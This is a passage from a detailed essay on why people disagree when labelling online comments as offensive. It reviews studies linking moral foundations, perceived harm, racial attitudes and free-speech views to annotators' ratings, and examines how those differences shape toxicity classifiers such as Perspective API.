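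Members of cluster 3 agreed less with one another than with outsiders. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret this kind of result as a sign that the grouping misses some other pattern of disagreement. This is plausible here, because people who reject the same moral statements needn't have anything else in common. One may dislike moralizing in general, while another may hold strong principles that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

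Some demographic groups also have a higher index than cluster 2. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' analysis of the same data, the index was 2.23 for people aged 50 or over in the Sinosphere and 2.17 for people who identified as neither men nor women. Both groups are small, with 104 and 41 people. The Sinosphere figure is high partly because these older participants agreed very little with everyone else (0.137/0.061). The index was almost the same for women (1.02) and men (0.98).

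A high index may also reflect careful rating rather than a shared outlook. Suppose everyone had the same opinion of every comment, but some answered carefully and others half at random. The careful people would agree more with one another than with the rest, so their index would be above 1. If carelessness is the only difference between two groups, the reliability across them should be roughly the square root of the product of their in-group reliabilities. Cluster 2's in-group reliability is 0.18. Assuming everyone else's is about 0.10, the reliability across the two groups would be √(0.18 × 0.10) ≈ 0.13, and cluster 2's index would be about 1.34. Much of its actual index of 1.46 could therefore come from consistent rating. The same may be true of some regions, especially where more people grew up with English.

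Region and moral profile are also not independent, since people from each region are unevenly spread across the moral clusters. Comparing people with similar and different profiles within the same region would separate the influence of moral profile from that of region, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

### Which comments divide people

Agreement also depends on what a comment is about. Davani and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the labels each comment received. The average was 0.47 for comments that mention a social group, 0.41 for the general selection and 0.31 for comments with moral language. The labels appear to be yes-or-no, which would make the maximum 0.5. On that scale, 0.47 corresponds to a split of about one third against two thirds, and 0.31 to about 11% against 89%.

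Comments about social groups divided people more than the general selection did, even though the researchers had picked the general selection for its potential to cause disagreement. The result for moral language is harder to interpret. The researchers did not choose the comments with moral language for being borderline, so many may have been plainly harmless or plainly offensive. The classifier that picked them out may also have made mistakes. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the more moral language a comment contains, the more it will divide people with different morals.

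One of the most divisive comments asked whether growing public support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes "God's law an iota". Annotators overall judged it offensive in Arab Culture, the Indian Cultural Sphere, Latin America and North America, and not offensive in Oceania, the Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. If a company recruited annotators from only one of these two groups of regions, the label would depend on which group it chose.

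This split doesn't follow moral profiles in any obvious way. Many people from both Arab Culture and Sub-Saharan Africa were in cluster 0, but the two regions were on opposite sides of the split. People who gave the same label may also have had different reasons. One reader might object to the condemnation of same-sex marriage, and another to the suggestion that most people now approve of adultery.

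### Judging attacks on celebrities

In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) studied "canceling", in which people publicly shame a celebrity for behaviour they consider wrong and try to exclude them from public life. The final dataset, CADE, contains 11,935 annotations of 2,094 YouTube comments on news videos about controversies involving six celebrities.

The 57 annotators were 30 students, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 researchers, and 38 were Italian. They filled in the MFQ-30 and watched each video before judging the comments. For each comment, they labelled the writer's stance (attacking the celebrity, defending them or neutral) and rated the comment from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable).

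Annotators agreed more about stance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.501) than about acceptability (0.222). People can agree that a comment attacks Kanye West and still disagree about whether the attack is acceptable.

Lo and colleagues then grouped the annotators by their five moral scores, using a method that starts with each person in a separate group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. This produced two clusters, of 41 and 16 people. People in the smaller cluster put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and membership in it correlated at 0.60 with loyalty, 0.76 with authority and 0.79 with purity. These correlations describe the clusters but don't validate them, because the method used the same scores to create them.

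Both clusters had an average unacceptability rating of 2.03. Differences appeared only when Lo and colleagues looked at each celebrity separately:

| Comments about | Weaker binding foundations (41 people) | Stronger binding foundations (16 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.K. Rowling | 2.12 | 2.06 | −0.06 |
| Kanye West | 1.76 | 1.71 | −0.05 |
| Lizzo | 2.72 | 2.59 | −0.13 |
| Halle Bailey | 1.77 | 1.90 | +0.13 |
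| Ellen DeGeneres | 2.05 | 2.27 | +0.22 |
| Andrew Tate | 1.78 | 1.66 | −0.12 |

The differences run in both directions, so they cancel out in the overall average. The clusters also differed on stance. For example, people in the cluster with weaker binding foundations thought that 71% of the comments about Tate defended him, compared with 61% in the other cluster.

Lo and colleagues report that the moral clusters differed significantly in their acceptability ratings for four of the six celebrities. They conclude that morality seems to drive disagreement over particular celebrities more than gender or annotator type does. Their averages don't support this for gender, since ratings differ by an average of 0.12 points across the six celebrities both between the moral clusters and between men and women. Both gaps are small compared with the differences between celebrities. Comments about Lizzo,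 for example, were rated almost a point higher on average than those about Tate.

Lo and colleagues' chi-squared tests also overstate statistical significance because they treat every annotation as independent, although each person was asked to judge 35 comments per celebrity. A few strict people among the 16 could therefore produce a significant difference. The idea that moral profiles matter for some targets and not others is reasonable, but testing it requires many more annotators.

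### The ecological fallacy

Even a reliable difference between groups is weak evidence about any one member. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of the individuals in it. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of white annotators, who may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, although a particular white annotator may not do so at all.

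One study tested whether information about annotators' demographic groups helps a classifier predict their individual judgements. It used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators. The basic classifier combined a shared language model with a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's own labels. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third kept these extra layers but assigned people to groups at random, to check whether any improvement came from the group information or just from a larger model.

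The group layers brought no significant improvement. For women, the F1 score was 0.622 without them, 0.623 with them and 0.624 with random groups. For men, it was 0.680, 0.677 and 0.676.

Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the basic classifier had already learned what mattered about each person from that person's labels, perhaps including the effects of moral values. Group information might still help with someone who has not labelled anything yet. The experiment did not test moral clusters, but the same caution applies to them. Maya could belong to a cluster whose members usually agree and still disagree with most of them about the remark on the holy book.

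Later work with larger language models had similar results. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that training models on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their ratings, while training on their own annotations helped by a relatively large margin.

Individual differences matter even when people only identify the moral content of a text. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) found that a classifier that models each annotator separately improved F1 scores over a standard one by about 20% for authority and 19% for purity, but only 10% for care and 7% for fairness. Annotators also agreed less about the binding foundations, which include authority and purity. Two readers may therefore disagree about whether a post concerns purity before they judge whether it is offensive.

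### Predicting one person's ratings

A moral profile might still predict more than age or gender, because it describes what a person cares about. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed Davani and colleagues' data to look for such effects. They randomly split the annotators in half and ran the same analysis on each half, to see which results would recur with new people. Their model allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others and some comments attracting higher ratings. It also shrank weak or uncertain effects towards zero.

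Care was the only annotator characteristic that had an effect on its own in both halves. This strengthens the evidence for the small link between care and offence, but not for a link with purity. Only about half of the effects recurred. Many involved a combination of reader and text, such as women giving higher ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution. Maurer and colleagues conclude that disagreement depends largely on how individuals react to particular comments. They did not test how well moral scores predict a new person's ratings.

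In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test, although they studied harm rather than offence. They asked 100 Americans to rate 150 requests to AI systems from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Participants also answered a 20-question version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and questions about their values, empathy and background. Together, these traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

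The 2.3% includes the contribution of other psychological measures, because Li and colleagues merged them with the moral scores into three broad factors. They add that traits could never have explained much of the variation, since most of it came from the requests, which they had chosen to range from harmless to dangerous.

They also had language models predict each person's ratings of 50 requests. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's predictions were from the actual ratings, depending on what information it had. Any ratings it received were for the other 100 requests.

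| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the annotators | 26.3 |
| The average ratings of all annotators | 25.4 |
| A written summary of the person's values, based on their ratings | 23.3 |
| The person's own ratings | 19.6 |

A person's past ratings helped most, and the newer GPT-5 did about as well with them (19.5). The summary of values helped less but still did better than the average opinion.

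That summary differs from a moral profile based on a questionnaire because a language model infers it from the person's earlier ratings of similar material. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that such summaries kept at least 70% of the useful information in a person's ratings and contained more of it than demographic details did. Groups based on the summaries also explained differences between raters better than the most predictive demographic groups. Values may therefore be a better basis for grouping people than age or gender if researchers infer them from judgements on the same task. It is harder to predict reactions to comments from an MFQ-2 score, which is based on answers about chastity, patriotism and fairness.

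## Perceived harm, politics and free speech as other explanations

A moral profile describes what a person cares about in general, so it may not explain their reaction to a particular comment. Two readers who care equally about other people's suffering can disagree about whether a comment hurts anyone, and they may differ in their views on race, politics or free speech. Researchers have studied each of these differences as an explanation for disagreement about offensive language. For some comments, these differences predict ratings much better than moral scores have so far.

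### Purity offences as perceived harm

Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality holds that every moral judgement rests on perceived harm. The "dyad" consists of someone who intentionally causes damage and someone vulnerable who suffers it. Schein and Gray (2017) argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that the more clearly an act fits this pattern, the more immoral it seems. To seem immoral, the act must also break a norm and provoke negative feelings.

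Schein and Gray define harm as the observer perceives it, so the victim may be a soul, a family or a nation. They therefore reinterpret Shweder's research in Bhubaneswar. In their account, the Brahmans objected to a son's eating meat after his father's death because they saw the father as a victim, believing the act would condemn his soul to eternal suffering.

The same reasoning can explain the disagreement over the homemaker sentence without reference to purity or loyalty. Two readers may both care about harm but have different victims in mind. One may believe the sentence harms women by narrowing their choices, while the other may believe children suffer when their mothers work.

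Defenders of separate foundations could answer that people feel disgust first and then invent victims to justify it. Gray and colleagues tested this by asking people how harmful various acts were, including rubbing faeces on a Bible. Participants perceived more harm when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think, which suggests that they weren't using deliberate reasoning to invent victims. However, people in a hurry may call anything they dislike harmful.

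In another study, the more harm people perceived in purity violations, the more they condemned them, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation can't show that the perception of harm came first. According to dyadic morality itself, perceived harm and condemnation influence each other, so people who already think an act is wrong also come to see it as harmful.

Schein and Gray accept that cultures have different values, but they see the foundations as labels for kinds of values, much like musical genres, rather than as separate causes of moral judgement. They point out that scores on the older questionnaire overlap heavily, with a correlation of 0.88 between loyalty and authority. They also consider explanations based on purity circular. If purity means a tendency to moralize sex, it can't explain why someone moralizes sex.

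### The defence of several foundations

Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto had already objected to earlier papers on dyadic morality in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They mainly objected that Gray and his colleagues had tested the modest claim that harm is the most important moral concern, then presented the results as evidence that it is the only one. Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept the modest claim, at least for Western cultures, and agree that people tend to infer a victim when none is apparent, but neither point shows that loyalty and purity are forms of harm.

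They also criticized the evidence that liberals and conservatives share one harm-based morality. It came from samples of 79 to 111 people in which moderates were counted as conservatives, so the studies could easily have missed a real difference. Even if everyone judges by harm, a theory still has to explain why a conservative sees harm in a privately burned flag and a liberal doesn't.

Gray has since studied that question with Jake Womick and Emily Kubin. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), people disagree about how vulnerable four kinds of targets are: the environment, the "othered", the powerful and the divine. Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable and invulnerable groups, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. Changing these assumptions in experiments also changed people's moral evaluations.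 This is good evidence that perceived vulnerability matters, but it doesn't rule out other influences. In studies that also measured how unjust, impure or disrespectful of authority an act seemed, these appraisals contributed substantially to moral judgement.

The two sides also disagree about what would count as a refutation. Haidt, Graham and Ditto say the foundations need not be separate mechanisms, so an act can seem both harmful and impure. Schein and Gray object that a claim this loose fits any result. But their own definition of harm has much the same weakness. If harm includes damage to a soul, to the social order or even to purity itself, critics will struggle to find a condemned act that involves no harm.

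### What the theories predict about offence

The theories do make different predictions if researchers measure perceived harm separately. Suppose Maya and another reader, Ruth, both think the remark about the holy book moderately harms believers, but Ruth has a much higher purity score. Ruth should condemn the remark more than Maya does if purity is a separate concern, but about equally if purity affects judgements only through perceived harm.

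In the 21-country study, care was more strongly related to offence than purity was, but this doesn't establish that perceived harm explains offence. A care score measures how much a person minds suffering, not how much harm they see in a given comment. Ruth could have an average care score and still think that the remark harms thousands of believers. The result doesn't refute Moral Foundations Theory either, since its defenders agree that harm is the most common concern, and many of the comments were insults with an obvious target. Davani and colleagues chose a theory with several concerns over one based only on harm or justice, and did not ask participants how harmful they found each comment, so their data can't be used to decide between the two theories.

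Offence is also not quite the same as moral condemnation. Schein and Gray give the example of someone who spits in their own soup before eating it. Other diners would be disgusted, but few would consider it a serious moral wrong. Swearing might likewise offend people without seeming seriously wrong to them. To test dyadic morality properly, researchers would have to ask whether a comment is morally wrong as well as whether it is offensive.

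Another rival theory, Morality as Cooperation, also includes several moral concerns, but its list is different. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues derive seven rules from recurring problems of cooperation: help your family, help your group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, divide resources fairly and respect other people's property. The list has close counterparts to loyalty, authority and fairness but not to purity. On this view, mocking a holy book might offend people because they see it as an attack on their group or its leaders, rather than as a kind of contamination.

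### Racial attitudes, politics and free speech

The strongest evidence for explanations other than moral foundations comes from the United States. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts. Five were hostile to Black people (for example, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"). Five contained swear words but attacked nobody (for example, a complaint about mosquito bites). The other five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans.

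Participants rated how offensive each post was to them and how offensive it could be to anyone, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Participants also rated how racist each post was, then filled in seven short attitude scales. The scale for racist beliefs, for example, includes items on whether discrimination is no longer a problem and whether minorities are "too demanding in their push for equal rights".

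The table shows how participants' attitudes correlated with their ratings of offensiveness. A positive number means that people with a higher score found the posts more offensive.

| Attitude | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swear words |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | Not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | Not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | Not significant |
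| Altruism | 0.38 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | Not significant |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Preference for "correct" English | −0.15 | 0.11 |

These are large correlations for research of this kind. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the differences between people in how offensive they found the anti-Black posts (0.51² ≈ 0.26), compared with an estimated 3% or so for care in the 21-country study. The comparison favors racist beliefs, because Sap and colleagues related a scale about race to a few posts about race, while the 21-country study related care to reactions to thousands of comments on all kinds of subjects.

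The scale and the posts also overlap in the opinions they express. Someone who thinks minorities demand too much will probably not object to the post "Where is white history month?", because it expresses nearly the same opinion. The correlation shows that people are less offended by views they share. This is useful when hiring annotators, but it doesn't explain why people hold those views.

The two columns also show that conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did and the swearing more offensive, so they are not simply harder or easier to offend. None of the attitudes was significantly related to how offensive people found the posts in African American English.

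In a second study, Sap and colleagues imitated an ordinary labelling project. The 173 annotators rated 571 posts and answered a single question about each attitude. Annotators with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but the effect was smaller (a coefficient of −0.13), and politics and support for free speech no longer had a significant effect on these ratings. Weaker results were to be expected, because one question measures an attitude less precisely than a whole scale.

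Some of the posts in African American English also contained swear words or slurs. Conservatives rated the posts in this dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. People who strongly supported the freedom to use offensive speech also rated them as more racist, so support for free speech doesn't make people more tolerant of every kind of language.

The target also affects comparisons between left and right. *Ideological (A-)Symmetries in Moral Judgments of Online Hate* reports preregistered experiments with 903 people in Germany and 490 in the United States. It finds consistent evidence that liberals and conservatives condemn online hate similarly when it targets groups their own side favours. A dataset that contains only attacks on minorities could make conservatives look generally less sensitive to hate than they are.

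### Whether moral concerns add anything

Sap and colleagues didn't use a moral foundations questionnaire, but two of their scales measure similar values. The altruism scale covers caring for the weak and equal opportunity, which resemble the care and equality foundations. The traditionalism scale covers obedience and respect for elders and customs, which resemble authority, and resisting temptation, which is closer to purity.

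The published correlations make it possible to estimate whether altruism still predicts offence among people with the same level of racist beliefs. For the anti-Black posts, the figures are:

- altruism and offensiveness: 0.380
- racist beliefs and offensiveness: −0.513
- altruism and racist beliefs: −0.641

The partial correlation removes the part of the relationship between altruism and offensiveness that racist beliefs can account for:

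(0.380 − 0.641 × 0.513) / √((1 − 0.641²) × (1 − 0.513²)) ≈ 0.08

When racist beliefs are held constant, the correlation between altruism and offensiveness falls from 0.38 to 0.08, so altruism adds almost no information. Racist beliefs still have a correlation of −0.38 with offensiveness among people with the same altruism score.

For swearing, by contrast, the correlation between traditionalism and offensiveness only falls from 0.25 to 0.19 after adjusting for politics. The correlation between politics and offensiveness falls from 0.17 to 0.05 after adjusting for traditionalism. Moral concerns therefore seem to add little to the prediction of offence at racism if racial attitudes are known, but they may add more than political leaning does to the prediction of offence at swearing.

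These estimates are rough. The altruism scale has only two questions, and a full questionnaire might retain more predictive power. More importantly, a variable that adds nothing to a prediction may still be part of the cause. If concern for equality makes people reject racist beliefs, and rejecting those beliefs makes them object to racist posts, then adjusting for racist beliefs would hide the effect of concern for equality. To test this, researchers would need to measure moral concerns and racial attitudes well before the ratings, preferably more than once.

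Moral concerns may also explain more when people judge whether hateful acts are justified, since Hoover and colleagues' results on that question held up after adjusting for politics.

### Reporting a comment

In an experiment for *Gendered Morality and Backlash Effects in Online Discussions*, Wilhelm and Joeckel (2018) asked 457 people whether they would report comments to the platform. They recruited participants through political groups and a German news magazine's page on Facebook. Some participants read hateful comments about women and sexual minorities, and others read replies that opposed such comments. The researchers varied whether the writer appeared to be a man or a woman. Participants also answered questions about their moral foundations and politics.

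According to the publisher's summary *Hate speech from women is judged harsher than that from men* (2018), women were no more likely than men to report hateful comments once the direct effects of other factors were accounted for separately. But women cared more about avoiding harm, and people who cared more about this were more likely to report hateful comments. This is only an association, like the small link between care and offence in the 21-country study.

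Participants also judged hateful comments more strictly when a woman seemed to have written them, and they were less accepting of women's replies to hate than of men's. Wilhelm and Joeckel suggest that a woman who writes a hateful comment breaks two norms, one against hate and one about how women should behave. When people report a comment, they are therefore reacting to who seems to have written it as well as to its words.

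*Reporting Hate Comments* (Wilhelm, Joeckel and Ziegler, 2019) considered users' moral orientation as well as the features of the comments. *Weg mit dem Ungeziefer!* ("Away with the vermin!"; Wilhelm, Ziegler and Jöckel, 2019), a German-language chapter by the same researchers, describes the effects of these features in detail. Its 457 participants each saw six pairs of comments about refugees and migration, chose the worse comment in each pair, and said whether they would report one, both or neither.

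The table gives odds ratios. The first four rows compare each kind of comment with political agitation, such as a demand that foreigners stay out.

| Feature of the comment | Judged worse | Would report |
|---|---|---|
| Call for violence or other action | 7.96 | 5.64 |
| Rumour | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| Conspiracy theory | 2.17 | 1.84 |
| Insult | 1.03 (not significant) | 1.23 |
| Direct rather than indirect wording | 2.08 | 1.56 |
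| Contains an excuse or justification | 0.72 | 0.54 |

People would pick a call for violence as worse than an otherwise similar piece of agitation about 89% of the time (an odds ratio of 7.96, or 7.96 / 8.96 as a probability). They would pick a comment containing an excuse as worse than an otherwise similar comment without one about 42% of the time (an odds ratio of 0.72, or 0.72 / 1.72). One comment with an excuse hinted at violence against a named man and then assured readers that the writer wasn't serious. Whether a comment attacked an individual or an abstract group made no significant difference.

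Excuses seem to reduce reports of a comment more than they improve people's opinion of it, and participants were slightly more likely to report insults than agitation, though they didn't judge insults to be any worse. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because participants had to choose a worse comment but could report both or neither. Still, these differences are a reason not to treat reports as a direct measure of offence. Wilhelm and colleagues did use willingness to report as an indicator of how unacceptable a comment seemed, and they stress that their participants' choices had no real consequences.

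The two experiments probably aren't independent evidence. They have the same number of participants, recruited in much the same way, and so may share a sample. The participants in the study of refugee comments were far to the left, with an average of 1.94 on a scale from 1 (left) to 7 (right). According to Big Think, both liberal and conservative participants in the gender experiment were more likely to report a hateful post by a woman. If the samples are the same, few of those participants can have been very conservative.

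### Wanting a comment removed

People can also find a comment deeply offensive and still think it should stay online. On the free speech scale that Sap and colleagues used, participants rated whether platforms should remove offensive posts. Scores on this scale had a correlation of −0.39 with how offensive participants found anti-Black posts, so the two measures share only about 15% of their variation. Many participants must therefore have found the posts very offensive but supported free speech, or found them mildly offensive but supported restrictions. However, the scale measures support for a general principle, and people may make exceptions for particular posts.

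People who want posts removed don't necessarily report them. In one survey on online hate speech, respondents favoured deletion and even criminal penalties, but were relatively unwilling to report hateful posts or reply to them. In five experiments on comments about party politics, vaccination, climate change and abortion, participants reported only about half of the abusive comments. A platform that relies on reports will therefore miss material that many of its users want removed.

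Who a comment targets can influence both how offensive people find it and how willing they are to act. *Too civil to care?* describes an experiment in which people found homophobic, racist and misogynist hate speech uncivil, but rated the homophobic version less uncivil than the misogynist one. People who see a comment as less uncivil may also feel less responsible for confronting it.

Political parties may also affect tolerance of hate speech. In *Framing Hate*, Armstrong and Wronski argue that Americans become less tolerant of it when someone presents it as a violation of a particular moral foundation or when a political party opposes it. Their two survey experiments allow a comparison between an attack on people (speech against Muslims) and an attack on a national symbol (speech against the American flag), and a person offended by both may still want to ban only one of them.

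## How annotators' values enter toxicity classifiers

If moral concerns influence annotators' ratings, they can also influence the scores of classifiers trained on those ratings. The evidence so far suggests that the influence is small for an average comment, but a majority vote can turn a small difference between annotators into a different label.

### From five ratings to one score

Suppose a panel of five annotators rates the remark about the holy book from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 or more counts as a vote for "offensive". In a second panel, two people with high purity scores replace two with low ones.

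| First panel | Rating | Second panel | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya (low purity) | 1 | Maya (low purity) | 1 |
| Tom (low purity) | 1 | Tom (low purity) | 1 |
| Ruth (high purity) | 3 | Ruth (high purity) | 3 |
| Ana (low purity) | 0 | Omar (high purity) | 3 |
| Ben (low purity) | 1 | Leila (high purity) | 2 |
| Average | 1.2 | Average | 2.0 |
| Votes for "offensive" | 1 of 5 | Votes for "offensive" | 3 of 5 |
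| Majority label | Not offensive | Majority label | Offensive |

The label changed between the two panels even though no annotator changed their mind. The remark then enters the training set with this label, and training adjusts the classifier to give similar wording a similar score. If panels like the second one label hundreds of remarks about religion, the classifier will probably give a new remark about religion a high score, and a platform that hides everything scoring above, say, 0.7 will hide it.

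Purity usually has less influence than in this example. In the 21-country study, ratings were 0.05 higher for each additional point of purity. Replacing two of the five annotators with people who score two points higher on purity would therefore raise a typical comment's average rating by about 0.04, compared with 0.8 in the example.

Small differences can still add up over a whole dataset. Suppose each of five annotators has a 30% chance of calling a borderline comment offensive. The majority will label about 163 of 1,000 such comments offensive. If the chance is 35% for two of the five, the number rises to about 190. If the 27 extra comments have something in common, such as mockery of religion, a classifier can learn to flag it.

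### Perspective API

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a score between 0 and 1. It still works in early December 2026, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December and stopped accepting new usage requests in February.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Researchers used it to filter language models' training data in 29 of the papers and to evaluate the models in 61. Its errors can therefore affect a model's training data and then go unnoticed when researchers test the model with the same tool. Perspective API's closure won't remove the original annotators' influence, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's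 datasets.

The influence of annotators' values on Perspective is hard to trace because Jigsaw, its developer, did not document who the annotators were. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders can measure this gap, but they can't tell whether it comes from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

The instructions also differed from the published definition, which requires a toxic comment to be likely to drive people away as well as rude or unreasonable. Hartmann and colleagues point out that annotators could apply the label if either condition held. A friendly message full of swear words might be toxic under the instructions but not under the definition.

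Jigsaw adjusted its toxicity score to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of readers would object to the comment.

### Agreement with people in eight regions

In Study 3 of their 21-country project, Davani and colleagues compared the majority rating in each region with Jigsaw's original labels and with Perspective's scores. The Jigsaw labels correlated most with majority ratings from Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Western Europe, but even these correlations were weak, which the paper defines as between 0.20 and 0.40. Perspective's scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the majority ratings, especially those from Latin America and Arab Culture. Ratings from the Sinosphere and Oceania correlated least with both.

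Low correlations were to be expected, because Jigsaw's annotators judged toxicity and the participants in the 21-country study judged offensiveness, which are different tasks.

The regional majorities were also unreliable, since each came from only about four people per comment. If *r* is the agreement between two individuals, the reliability of an average of *n* people is

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

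and the highest correlation that anything else can be expected to reach with this average is the square root of the reliability. In-group reliability was 0.14 in North America and 0.09 in the Sinosphere. With four people, this gives maximum correlations of about 0.63 and 0.53. Even a perfect predictor of regional opinion would therefore seem mediocre, and more so in the Sinosphere.

Davani and colleagues suggest that Perspective may match Latin America, Arab Culture and Sub-Saharan Africa better because companies recruit many annotators in the Global South. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess without records of Jigsaw's annotators.

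They also tested whether Perspective agrees more with people who have particular moral concerns. Each additional point of care was associated with 0.027 higher agreement (p < 0.001), while purity had no reliable relationship with it (−0.006, p = 0.108). They don't explain how they calculated agreement. If it is the share of comments on which a person and Perspective reach the same verdict, one point of care corresponds to about one comment in 35, and the difference between the lowest and highest possible care scores to fewer than four.

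The care result also has a simple explanation that doesn't involve shared values. Perspective's scores for these comments averaged 0.39 out of 1, while people's ratings, converted to the same scale, averaged below 0.3 in every region. People who value care more gave somewhat higher ratings, which would bring them closer to Perspective's scores.

### An earlier study with a different regional order

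Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, had reached a different conclusion about whose judgements datasets and classifiers match. They asked 484 online volunteers to judge 300 texts from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, and compared each group's average judgement with the dataset's labels and with Perspective's scores. These are some of the correlations by the country where volunteers had lived longest:

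| Group of countries | Number of judgements | Dynahate labels | Perspective scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 4,025 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Confucian | 154 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Protestant Europe | 387 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| African-Islamic | 234 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Latin American | 65 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align mostly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Dynahate's labels fit this pattern, and its annotators were mostly young, white and British. Perspective fits it less well, since its correlation with white volunteers (0.29) was the lowest for any ethnic group, a result Santy and colleagues call unexpected.

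However, group size could explain much of the pattern. The English-speaking group provided about 13 judgements per text, while most other groups provided about one or fewer. Agreement within the English-speaking group was 0.40, so by the formula above, the maximum correlation would be about 0.95 for the average judgement of 13 such people but only 0.63 for one person's judgement. If the English-speaking group had provided one judgement per text, its correlation with Dynahate would have dropped from 0.70 to about 0.47, the same as the Confucian group's.

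In the later 21-country study, Latin America was among the regions whose judgements Perspective matched best, but it is last in the table above. The later study is better evidence for that region because it had 549 Latin American participants, compared with 65 judgements in the earlier one. But the two studies used different comments, and one was about hate speech while the other was about offensiveness. It is still unclear whose judgements Perspective matches best.

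### Stereotypes in labels and errors

Annotators' opinions of the people a post attacks may affect their labels, as may their moral concerns. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) examines whether stereotypes influence individual annotators, majority labels and classifiers.

First, 857 Americans rated how warm and competent they considered a typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and liberals. They then decided whether 56 Gab posts about these groups were hate speech. For each additional point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, people labeled posts about that group hate speech about 3% more often, or about 23% more often at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Perceived warmth made no significant difference.

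The researchers next examined the majority labels of the larger Gab collection. They had no stereotype ratings from its annotators, so they used word vectors to measure how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence. Posts about groups associated with competence were less likely to be labeled hate speech, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The annotators may have paid special attention to marginalized groups. But Gab users may also attack these groups more often, in which case the labels would reflect the posts rather than the annotators' stereotypes.

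Finally, they trained three kinds of classifier on the majority labels. All three were more likely to flag harmless posts that mentioned groups associated with less warmth and competence. One classifier flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". Two classifiers missed more hate against groups associated with less competence, but the third missed less.

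This is weaker evidence that classifiers learn annotators' stereotypes than the title suggests. The researchers counted a prediction as an error if it differed from the majority label, so a classifier that copied every prejudice in the labels would have made no errors. The classifiers were wrong more often with some groups, and these tended to be groups that annotators also disagreed about. One possible reason is that inconsistent labels are harder to learn from.

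Hartmann and colleagues later cited this study in arguing that any successor to Perspective should publish its annotation instructions and information about its annotators. Researchers could then test whether errors like these come from the labels.

### Alternatives to the majority label

Orlikowski and colleagues tested one alternative, a classifier that predicts each annotator's ratings separately. For the remark about the holy book, it might predict that Ruth, Omar and Leila will object and that Maya and Tom won't. A platform can still take the majority of these predictions, but it can also see who disagrees. The method needs many labels from each person, and it can't predict a new annotator's ratings without some information about that person.

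Another option is to predict the distribution of ratings. The second panel's label would then be 0.6, because three of five people objected, instead of 1. The difference matters because of how training works. A common method is to minimize

loss = −[t × ln(q) + (1 − t) × ln(1 − q)]

where *t* is the label and *q* is the classifier's score. With a majority label of 1, raising the score from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces the loss from 0.51 to 0.11, so training pushes the score towards certainty. With a label of 0.6, the same change increases the loss from 0.67 to 0.98, and the best possible score is 0.6. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to give scores of this kind, which reflect how far people agree. But the score contains no information about who objected. If the 60% who object to an insult are mostly its targets, a platform may want to know that.

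In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a platform decides what kinds of people should sit on a panel. A model predicts how each of them would judge a comment and combines the predictions into a verdict. The remark would stay up with the first panel above and come down with the second. Annotators' values still influence the verdict, but the platform has to choose the panel openly instead of leaving its make-up to whoever signed up for the work.

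Moral profiles could help any method that predicts individual annotators' ratings, especially those of new annotators. Davani and colleagues noted when they published the D3code dataset in 2024 that existing models of annotators left out psychological profiles. The closest test described so far is PluriHarms, in which moral scores and other personal traits together explained little of the variation in ratings of harmful requests. Neither study measured how much adding moral profiles would improve a toxicity classifier. The weak link between care and offence suggests that the improvement would be small for average comments, though it could be larger for some, such as comments about religion.

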